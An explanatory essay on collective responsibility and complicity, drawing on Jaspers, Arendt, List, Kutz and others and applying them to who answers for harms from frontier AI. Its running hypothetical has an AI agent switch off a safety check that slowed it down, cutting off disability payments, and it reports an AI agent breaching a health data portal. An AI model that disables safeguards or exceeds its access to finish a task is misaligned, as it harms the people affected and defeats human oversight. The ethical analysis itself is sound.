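# What citizens, investors and employees owe when firms and states build risky technology

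## What does it mean to share responsibility for what others do?

People sometimes have to answer for, pay for or put right a harm that others did, because they belong to the group that did it or because they supported it. Philosophers call this collective responsibility. Much of the modern debate goes back to the crimes of Nazi Germany, but the same questions come up when a government or company builds something that puts strangers at risk, such as nuclear weapons or, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Few people decide to build such things, but many vote for the governments that allow them, own shares in the firms that build them, or work there.

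Suppose an AI company trains an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, and sells it to a government to clear a backlog of disability claims. A safety check in the claims system slows the agent down, so it switches the check off and wrongly stops payments to thousands of people. Some of them lose their homes before an official notices. An engineer at the company wrote the tests that should have caught this behaviour. A nurse owns a small share of the company through her pension fund and has never looked at what the fund holds. A voter helped to elect the government that permitted the product and then bought it. What could the company and each of these three people be responsible for?

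The parties in this imaginary case have real counterparts. At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The computing power costs enormous sums. Investors provide much of the money, and customers pay a growing amount. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Google's parent company, Alphabet, trades on the stock market, so a pension fund that tracks the market owns some of it. By November, Anthropic had also filed to sell shares to the public.

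Governments both buy AI systems and regulate them. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon and the company fell out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). People fear fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs and weapons that kill without a human decision. AI agents have already entered systems they should not have. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents breached a data portal of Australia's Medicare health system, according to Information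 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The gravest fear is that people will lose control, perhaps permanently, of systems more capable than themselves.

### Cause, blame, repair and duty

"Responsible" can mean several things, and whether the engineer, the nurse and the voter share responsibility depends on which meaning is intended. Sometimes it means only "a cause of". In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down, though nobody would blame the gasket. In this sense, the engineer's tests helped cause the loss of the homes. The nurse contributed much less, since her fund probably bought its shares from another investor and the company received none of the money.

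A person can help cause a harm without being to blame for it. A shipwreck has many causes, and people single out the captain because they think the captain ought to answer for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what excuses a person. Most lists include coercion and force of circumstance, and what these excuses share seems to be a lack of control. Whether the engineer is to blame therefore depends largely on what she knew and could do. She is a candidate for blame if she saw the agent switch off checks during testing and approved it anyway to meet a deadline, but probably not if her managers hid those results from her. It is hard to see so far what anyone would blame the nurse for, since her employer enrolled her in the fund by default.

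Blame does not closely match harm either. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a group of people who all drive home drunk, one of whom has an accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* reports his argument that only that driver is guilty of the injury, but that he is not necessarily more at fault than the others. An engineer at a rival firm who skipped the same tests, but whose product happened to go to a more careful customer, is like the drunk drivers who got home.

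Remedial liability is responsibility for the cost of putting things right, and it can fall on people who did nothing wrong. Anglo-American law sometimes makes parents pay for what their young children do. If a court orders the AI company to compensate the claimants, the nurse's pension loses a little value. If the government pays, the money comes from taxpayers, including those who campaigned against the contract. Neither the court nor the government is accusing the nurse or the taxpayers of wrongdoing.

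Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help change or prevent something, whether or not one is to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) treats repair and prevention together under this heading, where the hard question is whether to assign the duty to whoever caused the harm or to whoever is best able to stop it. Repair and prevention are worth separating because they often fall to different people. A taxpayer who funds the compensation may not know how to prevent the next failure, while an engineer who joins the company a week after the failure, and so caused none of it, may soon know better than anyone.

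### The group and its members

People who say that "the company" is to blame may not mean anyone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "collective responsibility" for the responsibility of the group itself, and "shared responsibility" for that of individuals who contribute to a harm, directly or through their membership in the group. Some philosophers deny that collective responsibility exists. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called it barbarous, arguing that only individuals can do wrong. Others reply that a company can be a group agent, with procedures that let it form its own judgements and act on them.

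Peter French, one of the defenders, distinguished two kinds of group. A crowd at a road accident, or everyone who fought in a certain war, is an aggregate, a set of people with something in common. A university or a large company has rules for making decisions and admitting members, and it stays the same body while its members come and go. In the benefits case, the company and the state are organisations of this second kind. The thousands of people whose pensions include the company's shares are an aggregate, since they have never met and cannot decide anything together. So "the shareholders are to blame" can only be a claim about individual shareholders. The company itself might be to blame, but French insisted that one cannot infer from this either that the engineer is to blame or that she is innocent.

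An aggregate of people can become an organised group. Larry May, who did much to develop the idea of shared responsibility, held that when a group has no decision procedure yet but has potential leaders and enough solidarity to set one up, its members share responsibility for harm they could have prevented by organising. Savers in a single workplace fund may be close to meeting these conditions, but savers scattered across the world's index funds are not.

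"Group responsibility" can refer to several kinds of liability, which Feinberg lists in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his work. All members may be penalised though only some were at fault, as when a navy cancels shore leave for a whole ship. All may share a fault that led to harm in only one case, as with the drunk drivers. All may have contributed to the harm, as in a mob. Or the fault may belong to the organisation and not to any member. The nurse's lost pension value is like the cancelled shore leave. The failed tests might turn out to be a contribution by several engineers or a fault in how the company makes decisions, and it would take an inquiry to find out which.

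Adding more people to a group also does not in itself reduce each member's responsibility. Michael Zimmerman gives the example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If they divided a fixed amount of responsibility among themselves, each could reduce their own share by recruiting more pushers, which seems absurd. Zimmerman concludes that every willing participant is fully responsible. Feinberg and May would instead assign responsibility according to what each person contributed, though Feinberg admits that this can seldom be done precisely. On either view, employees are not excused merely because their company has a large staff.

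### Jaspers's four kinds of guilt

The philosopher Karl Jaspers and his former student Hannah Arendt both asked what ordinary Germans had to answer for after 1945. In *Guilty Subjects and Political Responsibility*, Schaap (2001) finds that both thought citizens carry a collective liability that comes with belonging to a political community and does not imply blame. The Allies had blurred this distinction with posters in occupied towns that showed the Buchenwald concentration camp, a pointing finger and the words "You are guilty". Schaap reports that many people responded indignantly that they had not known and could not have done anything.

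Jaspers responded in *The Question of German Guilt* (1946), a book of his lectures, by distinguishing four kinds of guilt that the posters had treated as one.

| Kind of guilt | What brings it on | Who judges | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Breaking a clear law, by acts that someone can prove | A court | Punishment |
| Political | Being a citizen of the state that did the deed | The victor, whom law and prudence may restrain | Reparation, loss of power or rights |
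| Moral | One's own acts, even under orders | One's conscience, in talk with close friends | Penance and renewal |
| Metaphysical | Failing to do all one can against a wrong that one witnesses or knows of | God | A humbler sense of oneself |

Jaspers's political "guilt" is really a liability, and he gave several grounds for it. Citizens share the benefits of belonging to a state, so they should share its penalties. Where its institutions let them decide things in common, they are answerable for the results. Even a dictatorship depends on a general atmosphere of submission. Jaspers held that opponents of the regime are liable too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers agree that people who openly resist their group's wrongs do not share responsibility for them. The two views seem compatible, because those writers seem to mean blame, while Jaspers meant having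 to pay. For example, a citizen who marched against the benefits contract can still owe the tax without being to blame.

Jaspers thought the four kinds of guilt were connected, because countless small moral failings, such as carelessness and convenient adaptation, create the conditions that make crimes possible. In the benefits case, an executive who hid test results from a regulator might be guilty of a crime, while an engineer who approved a release she privately doubted would face a moral question that no court can settle for her. One part of Jaspers's scheme does not apply here. In 1945 the victor decided what politically liable citizens owed, but in peacetime that decision falls to courts and legislatures, which those citizens elect or pay for.

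Metaphysical guilt has drawn the most criticism. Critics say it separates responsibility from control and ignores that people are separate individuals who should answer for their own conduct. Both objections are strong if the aim is to blame anyone. But Jaspers left judgment of this guilt to God and did not want people to charge each other with it, so the objections count for less against him than against successors such as Juha Räikkä, who holds that even a dissenter may be blameworthy for what the group does.

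### Arendt on guilt and membership

In *Collective Responsibility*, a 1968 response to Feinberg, Arendt (1987) accepts that people can be liable for things they have not done, but denies that they can be guilty of them. Guilt, she writes, "always singles out; it is strictly personal". In her view, it attaches to an act, and people who say they feel guilty for the sins of their parents or their nation are speaking metaphorically.

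Arendt had a practical reason to insist on this. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (2023), a 1964 essay reprinted by the Montréal Review, she recalled that in postwar Germany people who had done nothing assured each other how guilty they felt, while very few of the criminals showed any remorse. This whitewashed the criminals, because "where all are guilty, no one is". Her example is a German justice minister who opposed giving prosecutors more time to charge Nazi murderers, on the grounds that further zeal in the search would make the Germans who were not murderers complacent. In a 1969 essay excerpted by the quotation site WIST (2021), Arendt added that when everyone claims guilt, the size of a crime becomes an excuse for doing nothing.

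The same thing could easily happen after the benefits failure. The company's chief executive might tell a parliamentary committee that all of society is responsible for AI. This may well be true if it means that everyone should help prevent the next failure. But if the committee takes it as an answer about blame, it will stop asking who approved the release.

Arendt's warning gives no reason to doubt that a whole citizenry can owe compensation or have a duty to press for change. But it does conflict with Jaspers's view of guilt in politics. He hoped that a spreading sense of guilt would purify German public life, while she thought, as Schaap explains, that guilt turns into sentimentality once people display it in public. The reception of Jaspers's own book gives his hope little support. Felix Lieb, who studied reactions at the time, found that the book attracted little notice and that Germans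 used its distinctions mostly to fend off an accusation they believed others were making.

A person can be politically responsible without being guilty. Braunstein (2023), in *Trois commentaires d'Hannah Arendt sur le concept de responsabilité*, quotes Arendt's two conditions for this responsibility: the person must be answerable for something she did not do, and the reason must be her membership of a group that no voluntary act of hers can dissolve. Arendt thought people bear this burden in return for living among others. Enns (2022), in *Guilt, Responsibility, and the Limits of Identity*, notes that on this view only outcasts, who have no political community at all, escape the responsibility, and that lacking a community is a heavier burden than the responsibility.

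The voter in the benefits case meets both conditions. The engineer and the nurse do not, or at least not clearly, because the engineer can resign and, in many countries, the nurse can move her savings. A worker in a compulsory pension scheme is closer to the voter. Jaspers was less strict, allowing that members of parties and other organisations may carry similar liabilities. But if Arendt is right, working for the company or owning part of it does not make anyone politically responsible for what it does. If the engineer and the nurse owe anything more, it must be on other grounds, such as knowingly contributing to the harm or, in the political theorist Iris Marion Young's view, taking part in the processes that produce injustice.

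## Can a company or a state be responsible, and what passes to its members?

The company in the benefits case can be to blame for the lost homes only if a company can do wrong at all. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that it can in their book *Group Agency* (2011), and List gives a shorter version in *Group Responsibility* (2019). He defines an agent as anything that represents how the world is, has goals for how it should be, and acts on those representations to reach those goals. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target and turns the heating up or down. A company with sales forecasts, profit targets and staff to carry out its plans easily qualifies.

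Anthony Quinton thought all such talk was metaphorical. In his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that most workers are. List is willing to accept this for the working class, which has no way of making decisions as a group, but not for firms and states. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with beliefs and aims, and some scholars of international relations do the same for states. List argues that we have some reason to believe something exists if our best explanations require it.

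Stephanie Collins gives a further reason in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023). Australia could permit a new coal mine through an act of parliament, a court ruling, or officials applying an existing policy. An official who secretly campaigns against the mine may still process the permit, and nobody can fully explain why she does so without mentioning Australia's decision.

### A board that overrules its own directors

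List and Pettit's best-known argument starts from a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the AI company's three directors must decide whether to release the benefits agent. They agree to release it if and only if it is safe enough and the need is urgent.

| | Safe enough? | Need urgent? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
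| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Each director is consistent, but the board's majorities contradict one another. The board finds that the agent is safe enough and that the need is urgent, which under its own rule means it should release the agent, and then votes against release. It has to overrule at least one majority. If it votes only on the two premises and derives the decision from them, it releases an agent that two of its three directors would have held back. If it votes only on release, it holds the agent back but cannot tell the government which condition the agent failed, because two directors think it is safe enough and a different two think the need is urgent.

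Suppose the directors also ask a third question, whether the company could shut the agent down quickly, and each director answers no to a different one of the three. Every premise still passes by two votes to one, so the board releases the agent although all three directors oppose release. List uses a case of the same form, in which a court of three judges finds a defendant liable for breach of contract though no judge thinks him liable. More generally, a group that votes on logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one and stay consistent. To act as a rational agent, it must sometimes adopt a view that most of its members reject.

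The arithmetic shows that a group's verdict can differ from its members' verdicts, but that is not enough to show that anyone can blame the group for it. A scoring system in figure skating can also produce a winner whom most judges ranked lower, and nobody thinks the scoring system has done wrong. So List, adapting his work with Pettit, sets three conditions for holding any agent responsible. The agent must be able to judge what is right and wrong and to act on those judgments. It must have the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it. It must also have the freedom and control needed to make those choices.

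A company can meet the condition about moral judgment if it has procedures for raising moral objections and acting on them, such as a safety committee that can stop a release. The condition about information is seldom hard to meet, since a company can investigate the effects of its products at least as well as any one person. The condition about control is harder. List says that the company must have had an alternative, and that its own decision must have made the difference. A board that considered a delay and rejected it seems to meet both requirements. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that List and Pettit never explain how a group controls what it does. They argue only that control is no more mysterious in groups than in people. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver have since tried to supply an explanation, arguing that a group has enough control if it responds to reasons.

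A company so badly run that it has no way of hearing a moral objection would fail these conditions and so escape blame. List's answer is to license companies to operate where the stakes are high only if they first show that they have the procedures needed to be held responsible.

### The case against blaming groups

H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility barbarous and thought people were guilty only of conduct that they themselves considered wrong. Later critics are milder but share his doubt that a group has the kind of mind that guilt requires. R. S. Downie argued that groups make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. Jan Narveson wrote that only individuals can "literally" bear full responsibility, which still allows for calling a company guilty figuratively. Matthew Baddorf argues that groups have no minds because a mind has to be conscious and groups are not.

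Defenders disagree about how to answer Baddorf. List accepts that companies feel nothing, but he thinks this means only that we owe them no moral concern for their own sake. He argues that they can still judge and choose. Collins thinks that a wrongdoer must be able to be aware of its own wrong. She argues that an organisation has this awareness through members who feel guilt in their roles, much as a motorbike gets its colour from its parts. A critic could reasonably reply that only the employees feel guilty. List's answer seems safer because it does not depend on whose feelings they are.

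Other defenders start from how people assign blame. David Cooper pointed out that we blame clubs and nations, and argued that this cannot be shorthand for blaming particular people, because a club or nation can survive a complete change of members. He admitted that blaming groups might still be a mistake.

The critics' other complaint is that blaming a group punishes innocent people. Stephen Sverdlik thought it unfair to blame anyone for a result they did not intend. A defender can agree, since blaming the company does not by itself blame the engineer. But somebody has to pay the fine, and the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that individuals bear the consequences whatever philosophers decide about the moral agency of organisations. The complaint is therefore strong against the view that the nurse deserves to lose part of her pension. It is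 weaker against treating her loss as remedial liability, which does not imply that she did anything wrong, though she is still owed a reason why she should pay.

Thompson also doubts that the debate matters much in practice, because a court can fine an organisation, and the public can condemn it, without settling whether it is a moral agent. This is true of compensation and deterrence, but the answer matters more to a claimant who lost her home and wants to know whether she is right to resent the company or only certain people in it.

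### Many hands

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it. Yet, as List recounts, nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm.

Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Braham and van Hees distinguish a void, where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the benefits case could easily be fragmented. The engineer might be responsible for weak tests, a manager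 for the deadline and a civil servant for failing to check the stopped payments, with nobody responsible for the whole outcome.

Thompson believes that inquiries usually stop looking for responsible individuals too early. An executive who pleads ignorance is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she didn't foresee the particular one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options, and they can still answer for the one they picked. By these tests, several people above the engineer would probably be responsible. But Thompson concedes that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed what the individual faults add up to.

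Such a shortfall does not alone prove that any blame is missing. The harm an individual causes can also be out of proportion to their blame, as with Feinberg's drunk drivers, and List accepts that nobody may be to blame for a stampede that nobody could have foreseen. He also admits that disliking a gap in responsibility is no reason to hold a company responsible. The ferry case differs from the stampede because the company had bad safety standards and could have improved them. That is a fault in the organisation, whether or not any one employee made a serious mistake.

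Criminal law often still requires an individual offender. Collins describes an Australian inquiry that found big banks had forged signatures and charged fees to dead customers, and that in 2019 held the banks themselves culpable. Under Australia's Criminal Code, however, a corporation generally commits a crime only if one of its employees, agents or officers does. The code also has a provision on corporate culture, but prosecutors have rarely used it.

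Thompson proposes giving named people the job of finding faults in an organisation's structure and getting them changed, so that these overseers can be blamed if they neglect it. They must be independent and know the organisation well. He admits that these two requirements conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friends on the inside.

### Bystanders, the public and the AI industry

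A crowd on a riverbank has no board and no rules, so on List's account it cannot be to blame as a group. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that such a crowd sometimes can be. She imagined strangers watching an attack that several of them could stop together but none could stop alone. She argued that such a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise itself into a group that could act. Stanley Bates replied that people who face the same emergency and can talk to one another are hardly random. On Schmid's view, knowing what they should be doing together makes strangers fit for collective blame, whether or not they have organised.

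Held also saw that blame passes to members differently in the two kinds of group. If a random collection of people is to blame, so is each person in it, because the collection is only those people. An organised group also has a method of making decisions, so if the group is to blame, it does not follow that any particular member is.

People sometimes hold "the public" or "the AI industry" responsible for the dangers of AI. Pettit (2023) includes an authorised voice and a capacity for commitment among the elements of group agency, which suggests asking whether anyone can speak for the group and bind it to what they say. A government can do this for a state, but nobody can do it for the public except through the state. The public also does not look much like Held's bystanders, because millions of people cannot confer on the spot and do not agree on what they should do.

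The AI industry also fails Pettit's test, because a trade association can lobby for its members but usually cannot commit them. But the industry is much closer to the bystanders, because only a few companies build the strongest models, their executives can talk to one another, and each company can make its own promises. If all of them thought a safeguard necessary and each waited for the others to go first, Held's argument would apply to them with some force. The case is less clear if they honestly disagree about which safeguard they need. Schmid's condition would then not be met, though Held could answer that they should at least set up a way of deciding. Competition law may also limit what rivals can agree to.

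### What members inherit

List compares a company to a person, whose muscles and visual cortex contribute to an action without performing it. Employees, unlike muscles, are agents in their own right, so he allows that they may be responsible for the parts they knowingly play. Some carry out the organisation's decisions, some authorise them, and others design the organisation. He counts shareholders and even regulators among those who may authorise decisions. But these individual responsibilities may not add up to the company's. When the board releases the agent against the wishes of all three directors, for example, nobody has voted for release.

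Collins counts employees, directors and shareholders as members of a corporation, and everyone with the right to vote as a member of a democratic state. The engineer and the voter are therefore members, but the nurse is a doubtful case because the fund holds the shares for her. Membership alone does not make anyone a wrongdoer. Collins asks whether a member enacted the wrong, endorsed it or failed to act against it, and would divide the cost of repair according to how far each member is implicated. Those who are not implicated may still owe something because they benefited, or because they can repair relationships the organisation damaged. An ordinary corporate fine is cruder, since it takes the same amount from every share, whoever owns it.

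Sometimes an organisation does wrong although no current member has. In *Who Does Wrong When an Organisation Does Wrong?* (2018), Collins imagines a three-member university committee considering a candidate for tenure. A majority finds him good enough at each of teaching, research and service, but the committee denies him tenure because each member thinks he fails at a different one. If they all judged honestly and none could change the rules, the committee has treated him unjustly though no member has. Yet people often feel implicated in what their organisations do, and Collins looks for a justification for this feeling. She proposes that the organisation's wrong gives each member a new duty to disavow it through their role. A member who keeps silent then does a wrong of their own, and to that extent the organisation also fails to disavow what it did.

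Arendt would have distrusted this starting point, since she thought that people who say they feel guilty for what others did are speaking metaphorically. But Collins's view ends up close to Arendt's, because the member is guilty for her own silence. An engineer who joined the company a week after the failure would not be to blame for the lost homes, but she could be to blame for staying silent in meetings where her managers denied that the company had done anything wrong. It is harder to say what the duty would require of the nurse, who has no role at the company in which to speak.

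## When does taking part make someone complicit?

The engineer in the benefits case may have more to answer for than her membership of the company. She wrote the tests that the company relied on when it released the agent. If the release was wrong, she may be complicit in it, meaning that she bears some responsibility for a wrong that is mainly other people's. Philosophers disagree about what complicity requires. On causal accounts, a person must have contributed to the wrong, or at least done something that could have contributed to it. The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that intending to do one's part in a joint project is enough.

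In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) defends a strict version of the causal view. On his view, principals, who commit the wrong, make a difference to the world directly, while accomplices always make a difference to what principals do. A woman who pays a hitman is his accomplice because she causes him to kill, though she does not kill anyone herself. Help that has no effect is therefore not complicity. Someone who lends a burglar a crowbar is an accomplice if the burglar uses it to break in, even if the burglar could have got in some other way. If the burglar leaves it in the van, the lender has only tried to be an accomplice.

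### The bomber crews over Dresden

In February 1945, hundreds of aircraft firebombed the German city of Dresden and killed up to 25,000 people. With so many aircraft involved, the firestorm would probably have been just as deadly if one crew had not flown. Yet Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, describes all the participants as implicated in it.

This conflicts with two assumptions that most people make, which Peter Levine sets out in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*: that I am accountable for a harm only if I made a difference to it, and only if I could control whether it happened. If both are true, each crew can reply that the city would have burned anyway, and none of them is accountable.

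Kutz rejects both assumptions. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), a person is accountable for what others do if she intentionally takes part in their wrong or in the harm they cause, "independently of the actual difference I make". She must have a participatory intention, meaning that she intends to do her own part in something the group is doing together. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, neither has made a picnic alone, but each can say "we had a picnic". A bombardier can say "we burned Dresden" in the same sense. According to Lawford-Smith's *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Kutz drew on testimony from people involved in the raid and found that they felt accountable for an act they had performed together, whatever difference each had made.

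Kutz expects some employees to deny that they intend to take part. One of his examples is an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company puts them in land mines as well as consumer goods. The engineer may have doubts about the company's aims, but Kutz thinks his constant dealings with the company are enough to show that he means to take part. Another example is Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings whose university laboratory gets Defense Department money for technology that will probably end up in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she could not plausibly keep believing otherwise.

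Pauer-Studer doubts this last step, because some people are very good at rationalising. She would ask whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution that the job depends on. This seems better than Kutz's test, which risks excusing the people who deceive themselves best.

Dresden is also a weaker case against causal accounts than it appears. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, point out that in an ordinary raid each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom no other crew's bombs would have killed. They also count acts that might have made a difference, which they call "potentially essential". If four marksmen hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, no single shot changes the outcome, but any one would have done so if the other three rifles had jammed. A single crew's bombs at Dresden can qualify in the same way.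 They add that the crews' acts together made up the firebombing, which suggests that the crews were principals, not accomplices.

Kutz himself comes close to this position in *Causeless complicity* (2007). He discusses an Alabama judge, Tally, whose brothers-in-law were hunting a man named Ross. Tally telegraphed an operator to hold back a warning meant for Ross, and the brothers-in-law killed Ross. The court thought it enough for complicity that Tally had taken away a single chance of life, whether or not Ross would have used it. Kutz agrees and concludes that an accomplice's act need only be one that could have helped.

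Gardner would still require an actual effect, but Kutz disagrees with Lepora and Goodin mainly about the accomplice's state of mind. Lepora and Goodin think it is enough that she acts voluntarily and knows, or should know, that she is contributing to a wrong. She need not join in, just as a householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop contributes to its project without joining the troop. The law has been divided on a similar point. In 2007 Kutz reported that British courts generally asked only whether an accomplice knew her act would tend to help, while most American courts asked whether she meant to help.

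### Ways of being involved in a wrong

*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013), a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes the exchange that prompted the book. A young soldier asked Lepora, a doctor with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered whether she had become complicit in any rape he went on to commit.

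She and Goodin distinguish complicity from several kinds of involvement that people confuse with it. Suppose the benefits agent failed its tests, and the company's executives hid this from the government and released the agent anyway.

| Act | What the person does | Example | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Agrees with others to do the wrong | Two executives agree to hide the results | Principal |
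| Cooperation | Shares the plan and carries out part of it | One rewrites the test report, the other presents it | Principal |
| Collusion | Cooperates in secret | An official privately helps them to word it | Principal |
| Collaboration | Goes along with someone else's plan | An analyst deletes a chart because her manager tells her to | Accomplice |
| Other contribution | Knowingly makes the wrong easier or likelier | A supplier who knows of the plan rents out computers for the release | Accomplice |
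| Connivance | Deliberately overlooks the wrong | An auditor sees the gap in the report and moves on | Accomplice only if it helps the wrong along |
| Condoning | Pardons the wrong | A minister forgives the company | The same |
| Consorting | Habitually keeps company with the wrongdoers | A columnist dines with the executives every month | The same |
| Contiguity | Stays close enough to seem to assent | A charity's director poses for photographs with them | The same |

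Lepora and Goodin also describe full joint wrongdoing, in which everyone makes an identical contribution, but they doubt any real case fits it. Their summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), explains that pardoning a wrong wholly in the past may be less than complicity because it contributes nothing to that wrong. But pardoning one false report could encourage another.

Being complicit means only that a person has a case to answer. In the review's example, Oskar Schindler contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews, and his complicity may have been the best course open to him. Lepora and Goodin therefore measure what they call *pro tanto* blame, the blame for the contribution before any good it did is considered.

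### Putting numbers on blame

Lepora and Goodin make this blame a function of four factors. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out as follows:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is the badness of the wrong. R is the contributor's responsibility for what she did, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily, whether she knew or should have known that she was contributing, and whether she knew or should have known that what she was contributing to was wrong. C is the size of her contribution, which depends on how central her act was, how close it was to the wrong in the causal chain, whether anyone could undo it, whether it was part of a pattern, whether she helped make the plan, and how far she and the wrongdoers responded to each other. S is how far she shared the wrongdoers' purpose.

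The arithmetic fits the book's rule that blame is zero if any of the three parts of responsibility is missing, because R multiplies everything else. It also fits the book's example in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress.

The numbers below are invented. R and C run from 0 to 1, and B and S from 0 to 100. The wrong is releasing the benefits agent while hiding its test results, and its badness is 80. The cleaner has overheard staff talking about the results and would struggle to find other work. The chip supplier's directors have seen a leaked memo about the results, and they want the release because it will bring more orders. The lead researcher knows what the executives are hiding. She did not make the decision, but she signs the technical approval the executives need, and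 she is keen to beat a rival to the contract.

| | R | C | S | R × B × C | R × S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chip supplier | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5 | 14.4 | 3 | 17.4 |
| Lead researcher | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30 | 50.4 | 27 | 77.4 |

These figures are rough, but their order is fairly robust. The researcher's blame score would still be higher than the supplier's if hers were halved and the supplier's doubled. If the cleaner had heard nothing and had no way of finding out, her score would be zero, however terrible the results. If the researcher had hated the decision but signed anyway, her score would fall only to 50.4.

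Oddly, B does not multiply the formula's second term, so sharing the purpose of a trivial wrong can add as much blame as sharing the purpose of a grave one. If the release were only a tenth as bad, the researcher's total would fall from 77.4 to about 32, and most of what remained would come from her attitude. Giving low purpose scores for minor wrongs could avoid this, but the formula does not require it. Lawford-Smith makes the more practical complaint that Lepora and Goodin never explain what a complicit person owes.

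### Too many accomplices, or too few

Lawford-Smith argues that Kutz's principle makes too many people complicit. She imagines Manu, who wants to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby. He shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Because he does this as his part in the game, he shares responsibility for the game. But she reads Kutz as also holding the reverse, which would make Manu's workmates responsible for what he did to the picnickers. Kutz could drop this second claim and keep most of what he says about the bombing of Dresden.

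Kutz has more difficulty explaining where participation stops. If constant dealings with a company show that the module designer means to take part in its projects, they may show the same about the cleaner. Kutz can answer that a participatory intention is only a threshold condition for accountability, so two people can both meet it and deserve very different responses. This is reasonable, but those differences must then be explained mostly by some measure of degree, such as Lepora and Goodin's. A similar difficulty comes up in the ethics of war. Some theorists hoped to use complicity to explain why soldiers fighting for an unjust cause are liable to attack and civilians are not. Lazar (2016) rejects this argument in *Complicity, collectives, and killing in war*.

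Kutz's principle also seems to miss people who contribute from outside. The chip supplier could truthfully say it only meant to sell chips. Shoppers who buy clothes from sweatshops do not intend to take part in exploiting anyone, so Lawford-Smith prefers Lepora and Goodin's account for them. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, starts from Kutz's principle but argues for expanding it.

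Strict causal accounts, by contrast, can excuse too much. Kutz describes a New Zealander named Larkin who overheard some men planning to burgle a liquor store and, without telling them, went to keep watch outside. The burglary was over when he got there. Kutz asks what we should say if Larkin had arrived in time but the burglars had never needed his warning. On Gardner's view, Larkin would only have attempted to be an accomplice, which seems too lenient if he stood ready to help throughout.

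Petersson, in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013), defends the causal requirement because holding someone to account for an event assumes that her actions help explain why it happened. That is a good reason not to blame Larkin for the burglary itself, but it does not excuse what he did, which could easily have contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin instead require a potential contribution. This requirement works for both Larkin and the chip supplier, and it still lets intentions affect how much blame each deserves.

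### Silence

Silence about a wrong often contributes nothing to it, so connivance is not always complicity. Lepora and Goodin describe a policeman who ignores a theft because the thief is his brother. If the brother steals again because he now expects to get away with it, the policeman has contributed to the second theft. Kutz likewise counts a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm as an accomplice to the burglary.

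Silence makes someone complicit only if they know about the wrong or are at fault for not knowing. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) discusses fertility clinics that sell extra treatments of doubtful value. A doctor may encourage patients to have these treatments without having learned that they do not work. She is wilfully ignorant if anyone in her job should know this, but her ignorance excuses her if a company has hidden the evidence.

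She must also be in a position to object. Gardner thinks failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, but often does not, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. The guard is well placed to stop burglars, and doing so is his job. A cleaner who interrupted a board meeting to complain about the tests would probably achieve nothing.

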